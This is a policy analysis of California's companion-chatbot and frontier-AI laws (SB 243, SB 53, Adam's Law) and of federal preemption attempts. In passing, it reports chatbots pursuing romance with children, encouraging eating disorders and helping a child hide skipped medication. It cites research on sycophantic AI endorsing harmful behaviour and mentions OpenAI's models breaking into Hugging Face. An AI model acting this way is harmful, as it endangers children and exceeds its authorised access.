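Padilla began trying to strengthen SB 243 within days after it took effect. On 5 January 2026 he amended another of his bills, SB 300, so that it would revise the section of SB 243 that sets out most of the operators' duties. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) records that the Senate passed it by 38 to 0 three weeks later and that an Assembly committee approved it by 12 to 1 in July. But GovBuddy shows that it went to the inactive file on 30 August at an Assembly member's request. By then Adam's Law was about to replace SB 243's special duties toward minors, so SB 300 had probably lost most of its purpose.

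Meanwhile, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had each been preparing a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. In California, a group that collects enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had combined their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, an alliance that KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called "a surprising turn of events". The act would have required companies to use technology that checks or estimates users' ages (age assurance) and banned advertising aimed at children. It also aimed to prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romantic relationships with them.

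Other advocates distrusted the ballot measure. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, later wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would have been hard to enforce. Business groups also disliked the ballot route. *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, praised the Legislature as the place where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table".

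Both sides had a practical reason to prefer a bill to a ballot measure. California legislators generally can't amend a law that voters passed unless that law permits it or voters approve the change, so a mistake in the measure could have lasted for years.

After Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the measure, Padilla wrote SB 1119, and Assembly members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote a parallel bill, AB 2023. According to the Assembly committee, both bills built on the measure's framework of age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits. OpenAI had already backed a measure with the same structure, which made the stricter approach harder for it to oppose.

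The three authors eventually focused on SB 1119, and LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that Padilla had the parallel bill set aside on 30 August. The Legislature passed SB 1119 the next day, by 64 to 4 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom had promised such a law when he vetoed AB 1064.

### Whether California acted too soon

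TechNet told legislators that SB 243 was too new to revise because there was "no empirical record" of whether it was working. TechNet was right that no such record existed, but several of the law's gaps are obvious from its wording. It has no rule against encouraging an eating disorder, and an operator can avoid duties by not learning users' ages.

More evidence of harm had also emerged by 2026. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to major AI companies about parents' reports that chatbots had pursued romantic relationships with children, encouraged eating disorders, and told a child how to hide that they had stopped taking prescribed medication. These reports were not court findings. SB 243 would have done little about most of the behavior they described.

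Evidence on flattery had improved too. In a *Science* paper that the committee cites, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot also made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Because the research examined quarrels rather than suicides, it supports a rule against flattery more directly than it supports time limits.

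### How Adam's Law deals with age

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT and similar assistants. The law exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for education and those that employers offer only to their own staff.

The text in GovBuddy lets operators either determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone. An operator that chooses to determine ages must first use the signal that devices and app stores will send under AB 1043. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that if the signal is missing, as it may be in a web browser, the operator must rely on the standard in California's 2024 social media law, under which the operator must have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor.

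The Attorney General proposed rules under the social media law in May. Companies could determine a user's age through facial age estimates, government identification, and other methods, but not through the user's own statement. Under these rules, Inflection could still keep children off Pi and avoid most of Adam's Law, but it could no longer rely on a notice saying Pi is for adults.

If an operator protected every user as a child, no adult would have to prove their age. But adults would also have a child's default limits, including two hours of use a day, and the operator could not lift them until it actually knew that the user was an adult. Many adults would probably prefer to show identification, so the privacy benefit may be small.

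### What operators must do for children

Most duties toward children begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to them:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe psychological or emotional harm that is foreseeable in a reasonable child;
- highly offensive and unlawful intrusions on privacy;
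- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks (standard published tests), it must justify not running other tests. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their results, but a chatbot operator has to publish only a general description of its protections.

By default, a child's chatbot can't use past conversations in new ones or send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. But for users aged 16 and 17, an operator may let the chatbot use past conversations by default if it has effective controls to stop this from weakening its safety measures.

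Maya, the invented 15-year-old, talked to an assistant from seven until eleven and began to describe her unhappiness at half past nine. Under the default limits, the assistant would stop her at eight, and if she came straight back, her two hours would run out at about nine. The limits could prevent long conversations, in which OpenAI admits its safeguards become less reliable. But they could also cut Maya off before she said anything that would prompt a crisis referral, and they have no exception for a child in distress. She could also switch to another company's chatbot, because each operator counts only its own users' time.

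An operator that judges a child to be in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm must alert a linked parent, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. The July version of the bill would have required operators to notify a linked parent by default within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk. The final rule is weaker, but it allows for children who would be in danger if a parent were alerted.

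If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of their conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could be decisive evidence in a lawsuit. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement to keep the logs of a critical safety incident.

Operators also may not sell children's personal information or use what a child says about themselves in a chat to target advertising. They may still show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location, device, or interest in a product during that session, so a child who mentions running shoes may see an advertisement for them. The July version would have required measures to stop chatbots from advertising any products in conversations with children.

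### What returned from earlier bills

The largest operators must have an independent auditor check their compliance by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause. The public sees only a general summary.

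The delay gives auditors time to develop the skills they need, but it may be too short. AB 1405's registry of AI auditors does not start until 2029, so some auditors may have to finish the first audits before they can register.

TechNet later confirmed part of what critics had suspected about how SB 243 lost its audit requirement. In its objection to Adam's Law, it wrote that legislators had removed the requirement "following industry engagement" about costs and the disclosure of company secrets.

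Adam's Law leaves out two other provisions that were cut from SB 243. Operators still don't have to count how often a chatbot raises suicide, and the law doesn't expressly ban rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had asked legislators to add that ban. The law instead deals with particular tactics, such as discouraging breaks or telling a child to come back often.

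These tactics are among 14 behaviours that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. AB 1064 listed six behaviours and would have barred operators from offering children a chatbot foreseeably capable of any of them. The new wording is better because an operator that has tested its chatbot carefully doesn't break the law just because the chatbot gives a bad answer.

| | SB 243 as signed | AB 1064, vetoed | Adam's Law |
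|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a child's protections | Users the operator knows are minors | From 2027, everyone the operator has not reasonably determined to be an adult | Every user, unless the operator determines that the user is an adult |
| Sex and romance | No sexually explicit images or direct encouragement of sexual conduct | No erotic or sexually explicit interactions | No obscene or sexual abuse material; no expressions of romantic interest |
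| Encouraging disordered eating | No rule | Covered | Covered |
| Flattery | No rule | Validation may not come before accuracy or safety | No excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context |
| Time | Break reminder every three hours | No limit | One hour a session and two hours a day by default |

Adam's Law closes much of SB 243's gap on written sexual content. Some explicit text might not meet the demanding legal test for obscenity, but the law's ban on expressing romantic interest should cover many sexual role-plays with a child.

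### Enforcement and what remains of SB 243

The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under Adam's Law. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent failure affecting 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $50 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek a court order to stop the violation.

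A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue over failures in crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or measures against the listed behaviours. They can't sue over a missing risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, and the law sets no minimum payment.

SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation still applies to the parts that remain in force. For users of all ages, those parts require a suicide protocol, a notice when users could mistake a chatbot for a human, a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and annual reports. If an operator had no suicide protocol and a child harmed themselves, the family might be able to sue under both laws.

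SB 243's three special duties toward known minors appear to lapse six months before their replacements begin. The requirement to determine ages is not delayed, so operators may have to identify children before they have to give them the new protections. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of notices for minors, and committee staff suggested aligning the laws. The gap may be a side effect of that fix. Legislators could have avoided it by keeping the old duties until July.

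### Supporters, critics and the final amendments

In April the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) listed Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, among the bill's supporters and the Children's Advocacy Institute among its opponents. By July the Institute had offered to support the bill if legislators added parts of a New York bill based on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children. The final law bans romance and claims of a special relationship, but doesn't ban friendship as such.

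Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had withdrawn their support for SB 243, supported the new bill. Oakland Privacy offered its support if legislators extended the bill's protections to adults and required audits every two years instead of every year. Legislators adopted the longer interval, but adults receive the new protections only if an operator chooses to apply them to everyone.

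Business groups opposed the July version unless legislators changed it. They argued that companies could not consistently apply its ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers, and that each missed notice could bring separate penalties. The American Innovators Network said that yearly risk assessments and audits would burden startups most. The final text replaced the ban on sycophancy with narrower wording about praise and flattery, tied risk assessments to new releases, and exempted smaller operators from audits until 2032.

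Late in August, legislators also dropped punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the victim's losses, and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to bill digests in CalMatters (2026). That duty would have covered dangers that the 14 listed behaviours miss.

Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that amendments on 28 August narrowed the situations in which families could sue. It also reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had tried to lobby Newsom before the bill passed, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week.

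OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter telling Newsom that the company "strongly supports" the bill, has the same date as those amendments. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI secured them, since it may have waited for the final text. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company also backed three other California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors.

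OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer this law to a stricter one. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) describes ChatGPT for Teens, a newly launched version with automatic protections, so the company had already built some of what the law requires.

In its letter, OpenAI particularly welcomed the effort to preserve "responsible uses of memory" for users aged 13 to 17. It argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and support longer learning projects. Both benefits are plausible, but memory also makes a chatbot feel more like a companion who knows the child. Under the final text, parents decide whether to turn memory on for users under 16, while an operator with adequate safeguards can make that decision for users aged 16 and 17.

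## Do federal efforts to override state AI law treat the two laws differently?

Proposals for federal legislation mostly treat the two laws differently. They have tended to exempt state child-safety laws while targeting laws like SB 53. The lawsuits and funding conditions available to the executive branch have no such exemption. By early December 2026, neither approach had displaced any part of SB 53 or SB 243.

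### What can override a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt (override) state law by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Even without such a statement, a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

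A federal statute could override all or part of either California law. If Congress barred states from making AI developers report safety incidents, SB 53's requirement to report them to Cal OES would end, but its whistleblower protections would probably survive. If Congress barred states from regulating what chatbots produce, SB 243's suicide protocol requirement would end, but its notice requirements might survive.

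An executive order cannot override state AI laws by itself, because it directs federal officials and does not bind states. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that state AI laws stay in force under President Trump's December 2025 order unless someone challenges them successfully. The law firm Baker Botts describes a process in which the Commerce Department refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The order does not require a referral, since it directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws "including, if appropriate" those that Commerce identifies, but the Justice Department still has to persuade a judge.

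### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year pause on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a version that would have withheld federal money from states that regulated AI. According to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025), Cruz first wanted to bar those states from a $42 billion broadband fund, and later only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Under the later version, California could therefore have kept regulating AI if it gave up its share of the $500 million fund.

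Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the pause would stop states from protecting children and recording artists. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened it to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including those on child online safety. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which favoured the deal, credits Blackburn with securing the exemptions. The compromise did not exempt frontier-safety law, and News From The States reported that the text still barred laws regulating AI models.

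The children's exemption was also seriously flawed because it covered only state laws that did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. LawAI, a legal think tank, thought this condition would cause a great deal of litigation and that the exemption seemed to miss the laws its drafters meant to save. A general law against child abuse images affects AI companies along with everyone else, but a companion chatbot law like SB 243 burdens only AI systems, so an operator could easily call the burden disproportionate.

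*What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, includes a similar objection from a coalition of more than 130 organisations working on children's safety, consumer protection and innovation. The coalition warned that states would have to prove that their child-safety laws met the test. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole moratorium.

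Blackburn then abandoned the deal, as her office confirmed to Axios (2025), and joined the Democrats' effort. IAPP reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because senators who were ready to accept the deal two days earlier also voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed.

Neither California bill had become law by then, and Wiener had yet to add SB 53's main duties.

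### The executive order and the task force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, two months after Newsom signed SB 243. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), seeks a "minimally burdensome" national policy and complains of 50 different state regimes. It uses several methods:

- The Attorney General must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
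- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on the list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
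- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state AI laws.

The order exempts child safety only in the last of these, the draft law, which may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state protections for children. The task force can still sue over those protections, and Commerce can still list them. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* warned supporters about this limit because many people had heard that the order spared child-safety laws altogether. It is unclear who secured the exemption. The order has no exemption for frontier-safety law.

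The methods would also affect the two laws differently. An FCC disclosure standard would compete directly with SB 53, which is largely a disclosure law. The order's criticism of states that regulate beyond their borders also fits SB 53 better, because SB 53 applies to frontier developers without specifying their location, while SB 243 covers platforms available to users in California.

The FTC's theory is a greater threat to SB 243 than to SB 53. SB 53 does not regulate what a model says, but SB 243 requires a protocol to keep chatbots from producing suicide content, some of which might be accurate. A company could argue that the state was suppressing truthful answers. The argument would be weak, because a chatbot that declines to describe a method of suicide and gives a hotline number is not deceiving anyone.

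The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026 with a memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force draws its members from several of the department's offices. The memorandum repeats the order's legal grounds, including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations, and contains no exemption for child safety.

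The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or SB 243. According to the law firm Proskauer, the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law after the order appears to have been against Colorado's. Colorado is the only state the order names. Its law required companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

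Even this may not have been the task force's work. The department's announcement doesn't mention the task force, and Axios got no immediate answer when it asked about the task force's involvement (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The case also offers little guidance for California, because neither SB 53 nor SB 243 regulates discrimination between groups.

No court ruled on the challenge before Colorado replaced its law in May with a milder one based on notices. The replacement is a partial success for the administration, since a state can weaken a law to avoid a lawsuit it might have won, although Colorado's legislators had other reasons to revise theirs. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement claiming that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed the law by then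 (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main federal attempts to override state AI law in the past year were the order, a White House framework for legislation and the FTC's proposed statement. None of these is a statute, and the list includes no FCC standard. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) describes a new group with a different job, which is to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

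### The proposals of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the recommendations the order had called for, but any change depended on Congress. The recommendations again sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order had already told the drafters to leave state child-safety laws alone.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft's focus on development fits SB 53 more closely than SB 243, which regulates whoever offers a chatbot to the public. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of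 advanced AI.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill devoted to frontier AI, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

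The bill's preemption clause closely matches what SB 53 regulates. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: incident reporting, third-party audits and risk transparency. A developer might argue that this would end most of SB 53's duties. California could reply that those duties are not "new", because they predate the bill, but the sponsors' wish for uniform standards would count against that reading. SB 53's whistleblower rules seem to fall outside all three areas.

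SB 243 would be much better protected than SB 53. The federal bill preserves state laws that protect minors and state rules for deployers and users of AI. The exception for deployers matters because SB 243's suicide protocol also covers adults, and the exception for minors might not preserve the protocol for them. But a company that both develops a chatbot and offers it to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, might argue that a state duty applies to it as a developer and so falls outside the exception for deployers. Companies could make the same argument about the audits in Adam's Law, though the exception for minors should defeat it there.

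Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules with federal ones. It would also require the independent audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk could reasonably prefer it to SB 53 if they trusted federal officials to enforce it and Congress to keep it up to date. But California could no longer add requirements in those areas when a new danger appeared, as it has been trying to do since the Hugging Face intrusion.

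The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor as of 17 September. On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan with "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones.

A federal floor, which would let states keep more protective laws, would be far better for SB 53 than the July wording, but someone would have to decide which law was more protective. If the federal act required developers to report every theft of a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would be weaker on that point, because it requires a report to Cal OES only if the theft leads to death or injury. SB 53 might still be stronger on whistleblowers. Comparing the laws provision by provision would keep the best parts of both, while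 comparing them as a whole might discard some of the good parts.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and the new House will have a Democratic majority. Trahan's version may therefore have a better chance there than Obernolte's original wording. A bill would still need to pass the Senate and, unless Congress could override a veto, get the president's approval.

### What the two laws do about federal rules

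SB 53 already allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

If Cal OES designated a federal reporting rule, Dogwood, the invented large frontier developer, could declare that it would follow that rule, and California would treat it as complying with SB 53 to the extent that it did. If Dogwood then failed to file a federal report, it would also violate SB 53, and California's Attorney General could seek a penalty. Because guidance documents qualify, California could enforce a federal standard that was voluntary everywhere else. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

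The federal rule need not require any report to California, so Cal OES might learn of an incident late or not at all. The option covers only incident reporting, so Dogwood would still have to publish its frontier AI framework and transparency reports and send Cal OES its summaries of risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers file their reports, mentions no federal substitute.

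SB 53 has two other exceptions for federal authority. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a defence contract that forbade Dogwood to reveal certain test results would prevail over a duty to publish them. It also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true under the Constitution even without that clause.

SB 243 has no equivalent provisions. It provides only that its duties add to those in other laws and that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part. If Congress passed a chatbot law without preempting state rules, operators would have to comply with both laws, and no California agency could accept compliance with the federal law as a substitute. However, the missing clause gives SB 243 no extra protection, because Congress can preempt a state law whether or not that law mentions preemption.

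### Whether the exemption for children protects frontier law

| Federal attempt | State child-safety laws | State frontier-safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Exempt unless unduly burdensome | Not exempt |
| Executive order: lawsuits and funding | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Executive order: proposal to Congress | Exempt | Not exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Exempt | Not exempt in three areas |
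| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | More protective laws stand | More protective laws stand |

Child-safety advocates may have preserved the states' power to regulate AI in general, including frontier models. The defeat of the 2025 moratorium is good evidence of this. Blackburn had no evident interest in catastrophic risk, but her withdrawal over laws on children and artists helped defeat a provision that would also have discouraged states from regulating AI models. Wiener could then expand SB 53 without that threat.

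But Blackburn had been willing to accept a deal that left state frontier AI laws subject to the moratorium. The deal failed largely because its exemption for children was too badly drafted for children's advocates to rely on. A clearer exemption might have kept her support, and the moratorium could then have passed.

That possibility supports the opposite reading, that exempting only child safety laws makes frontier AI laws easier to override. A legislator who would never vote to cancel a law on chatbots and suicide might vote for a bill that kept that law but cancelled state rules on AI developers. The FRONTIER Act's original wording had roughly this structure, although it offered federal rules in exchange. Congress has not voted on such a bill, so there is no direct evidence that the exemption would win enough votes to change the outcome.

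The second reading seems to be the better guide to future bills, because their drafters have had time to learn from the Blackburn deal. Child-safety groups protected frontier AI law in 2025 when their own laws were also in danger, and a reliable exemption for child-safety laws would remove that reason to fight federal preemption. They still have reason to oppose the executive order, since the task force could sue over SB 243 or Adam's Law as freely as over SB 53.

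## Did child-safety rules and catastrophic-risk rules help each other or compete?

The child-safety and catastrophic-risk agendas probably helped each other a little, through a few legislators and groups that worked on both. There is no good evidence that either held the other back in California. But the record is limited, and coincidence explains much of it almost as well as mutual help does.

If the two agendas supported each other, the same groups should sponsor both kinds of bill, the same legislators should vote for both, and provisions from one should appear in the other. If they competed, a gain for one should reduce something the other needed, such as hearing time, staff, donations or the governor's willingness to sign another bill that technology companies dislike. If they were independent, each bill should pass or fail because of its own contents, opponents and evidence.

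Bills can compete for attention without anyone intending it. A legislator whose only technology adviser spends August on chatbots may never learn what is in the frontier bill. In a bargain, a company or trade group deliberately accepts one rule to stop another. Bargains tend to leave evidence, such as a trade group changing sides or a governor citing the milder bill when he vetoes the stricter one.

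### The bargain of 2025

Both of those kinds of evidence exist for 2025, but they connect two bills on chatbots and children. As Lima-Strong reported, several trade groups came to prefer SB 243 to AB 1064, and Newsom then cited SB 243 when he vetoed AB 1064. Nobody has published an explicit promise, so this may have been an understanding rather than a deal.

Child-safety groups also treated the two bills as rivals. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported that nearly 70 organisations supported AB 1064 by 22 September, and again presented it as the only bill that would protect children from companion chatbots.

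There is no public evidence that anyone offered to accept SB 53 or SB 243 in exchange for the defeat of the other, and TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce remained listed as opponents of both. Such a trade would have made little sense, because a chatbot law would not have satisfied anyone worried about AI-designed pathogens.

Legislators narrowed SB 243 on 4 September 2025, and SB 53 and AB 1064 the next day. The California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis *AB 1064* (2025) notes that the amendments to AB 1064 removed its whistleblower protections, in the same week that legislators cut back those in SB 53. Pressure from the same trade groups, which were raising similar objections to several AI bills before the session ended, is a likelier explanation than a trade between the two agendas. A trade should have left one side's bill stronger, but all of the bills lost provisions.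 A private deal is still possible, because Newsom's office took part in talks on both SB 53 and SB 243.

### Three sessions compared

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and signed more than a dozen laws on present harms, which he praised in his veto message. The two kinds of rules may have competed, since signing the easier laws could have let him reject the harder one without seeming idle. SB 1047's strictness explains the veto at least as well, because a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill on catastrophic risk.

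In 2025, Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Padilla, who wrote SB 243, voted for each other's bills. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses recorded Padilla's votes for SB 53 in committee in March and on the Senate floor in May. The California Legislature's final analysis of SB 243 records Wiener's votes for that bill in two committees and on the floor. Wiener also voted for AB 1064 in committee in July. These votes are weak evidence of an alliance, because Padilla cast his before SB 53 contained its main duties and Democratic senators often vote for each other's bills.

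Six of the 23 organisations that registered support for AB 1064 also backed SB 53, including Common Sense Media, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. But the overlap was limited to groups with broad interests. Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, which work on catastrophic risk, did not register support for AB 1064, and the pediatricians who backed AB 1064 did not register support for SB 53.

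Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is the clearest link between the two agendas. She wrote AB 1064, her committee added audits to SB 53, and she presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor. According to *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, the original AB 1064 would also have required safety audits of companies' models. She may therefore have carried the idea of compulsory audits from one bill to the other, although the governor's expert report had also recommended outside evaluation.

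The 2026 session looks much more like competition. On 10 September Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, including Adam's Law, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two others. AB 1709 bans addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16, and AB 226 replaces an earlier children's design law with stricter rules. All of these are mandatory for companies, whereas for frontier models California produced a voluntary audit scheme, a registry of auditors and an executive order requesting recommendations.

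The different schedules of the two agendas explain this contrast better than competition does. Padilla had been trying to strengthen SB 243 since January, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI had already drafted a framework for legislators to build on. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI did not propose a stronger SB 53 until ten days before the session ended. Legislators could hardly have written a careful frontier AI law in that time, even if they had done no work on child safety.

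California's children's laws also had problems unrelated to frontier AI. By September 2025, courts had blocked a law limiting addictive feeds and the design law that AB 226 later replaced. Part of the surge of legislation in 2026 was an attempt to make up for these setbacks.

Newsom kept regulating AI after 10 September, which suggests that the children's bills had not used up his willingness to do so. He signed the executive order on frontier AI on 18 September and SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, on 30 September. His administration's proposals for frontier AI in November were stricter than anything in SB 53. He was about to leave office, though, and may have cared less about the industry's reaction than he had in 2025.

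If child-safety and catastrophic-risk work competed, it was most plausibly for Bauer-Kahan's time. In August 2026 she was questioning officials about SB 53 while finishing Adam's Law and AB 1405, the auditor registry bill. There is no sign that she dropped any frontier work as a result. Senator Josh Becker, who co-authored SB 243 with Padilla, also introduced December's bill to limit self-improving AI. When the same few people lead both causes, they can carry ideas from one to the other, but their time is the scarcest resource that both causes need.

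The table shows which hypothesis each fact supports, and how strongly.

| Session | Fact | Supports | Strength | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Newsom signed laws on present harms and vetoed SB 1047 | Competition | Weak | SB 1047 was much stricter |
| 2024–2025 | Newsom signed one mild bill and vetoed one strict bill on each subject | Independence | Moderate | Only four decisions |
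| 2025 | Padilla and Wiener voted for each other's bills | Mutual support | Weak | Democratic senators often do this |
| 2025 | Six groups backed both SB 53 and AB 1064 | Mutual support | Weak | Registering support costs little |
| 2025 | Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064 and helped to pass SB 53 | Mutual support | Moderate | One legislator |
| 2025 | Trade groups preferred SB 243 to AB 1064, and Newsom cited SB 243 in his veto | A bargain between two child-safety bills | Strong | No explicit promise is public |
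| 2026 | Children got binding rules; frontier audits stayed voluntary | Competition | Weak | The frontier proposals came too late |
| 2026 | California's push for stronger frontier rules followed the Hugging Face intrusion | Independence | Moderate | Anger over chatbots may have made officials readier to act |
| 2026 | Bauer-Kahan and Becker led work on both subjects | Mutual support | Moderate | Their time is limited |

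Adam's Law may also borrow a threshold from SB 53. It exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032, and SB 53 uses the same figure to define a large frontier developer, though a shared round number is weak evidence of copying. The audits may matter more to frontier safety in the long run. By 2029 the largest chatbot companies must hire outside auditors to check how they protect children, which will make it harder for them to argue that independent audits are impractical. However, auditors who can recognise dangerous dieting advice may not have the expertise to assess catastrophic risks such as those involving pathogens.

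### Why two signatures cannot show a cause

Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 in the same session, but that is very weak evidence that child-safety rules and catastrophic-risk rules didn't compete.

Newsom's signing of both bills is only weak evidence about whether they helped each other or competed. Suppose that he had an 80% chance of signing either bill on its own. If the bills were independent, he would sign both 64% of the time. If they supported each other, so that signing the first raised the chance of the second to 90%, he would sign both 72% of the time. If they competed, so that signing the first lowered that chance to 60%, he would sign both 48% of the time. Someone who first thought the three hypotheses equally likely would, after seeing both signatures, put mutual support at about 39%, independence at 35% and competition at 26%.

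The spread of ChatGPT, a large Democratic majority and the lack of a federal law also made it easier to pass any AI bill in California in 2025. These conditions would have helped both SB 53 and SB 243 pass even if neither bill had affected the other.

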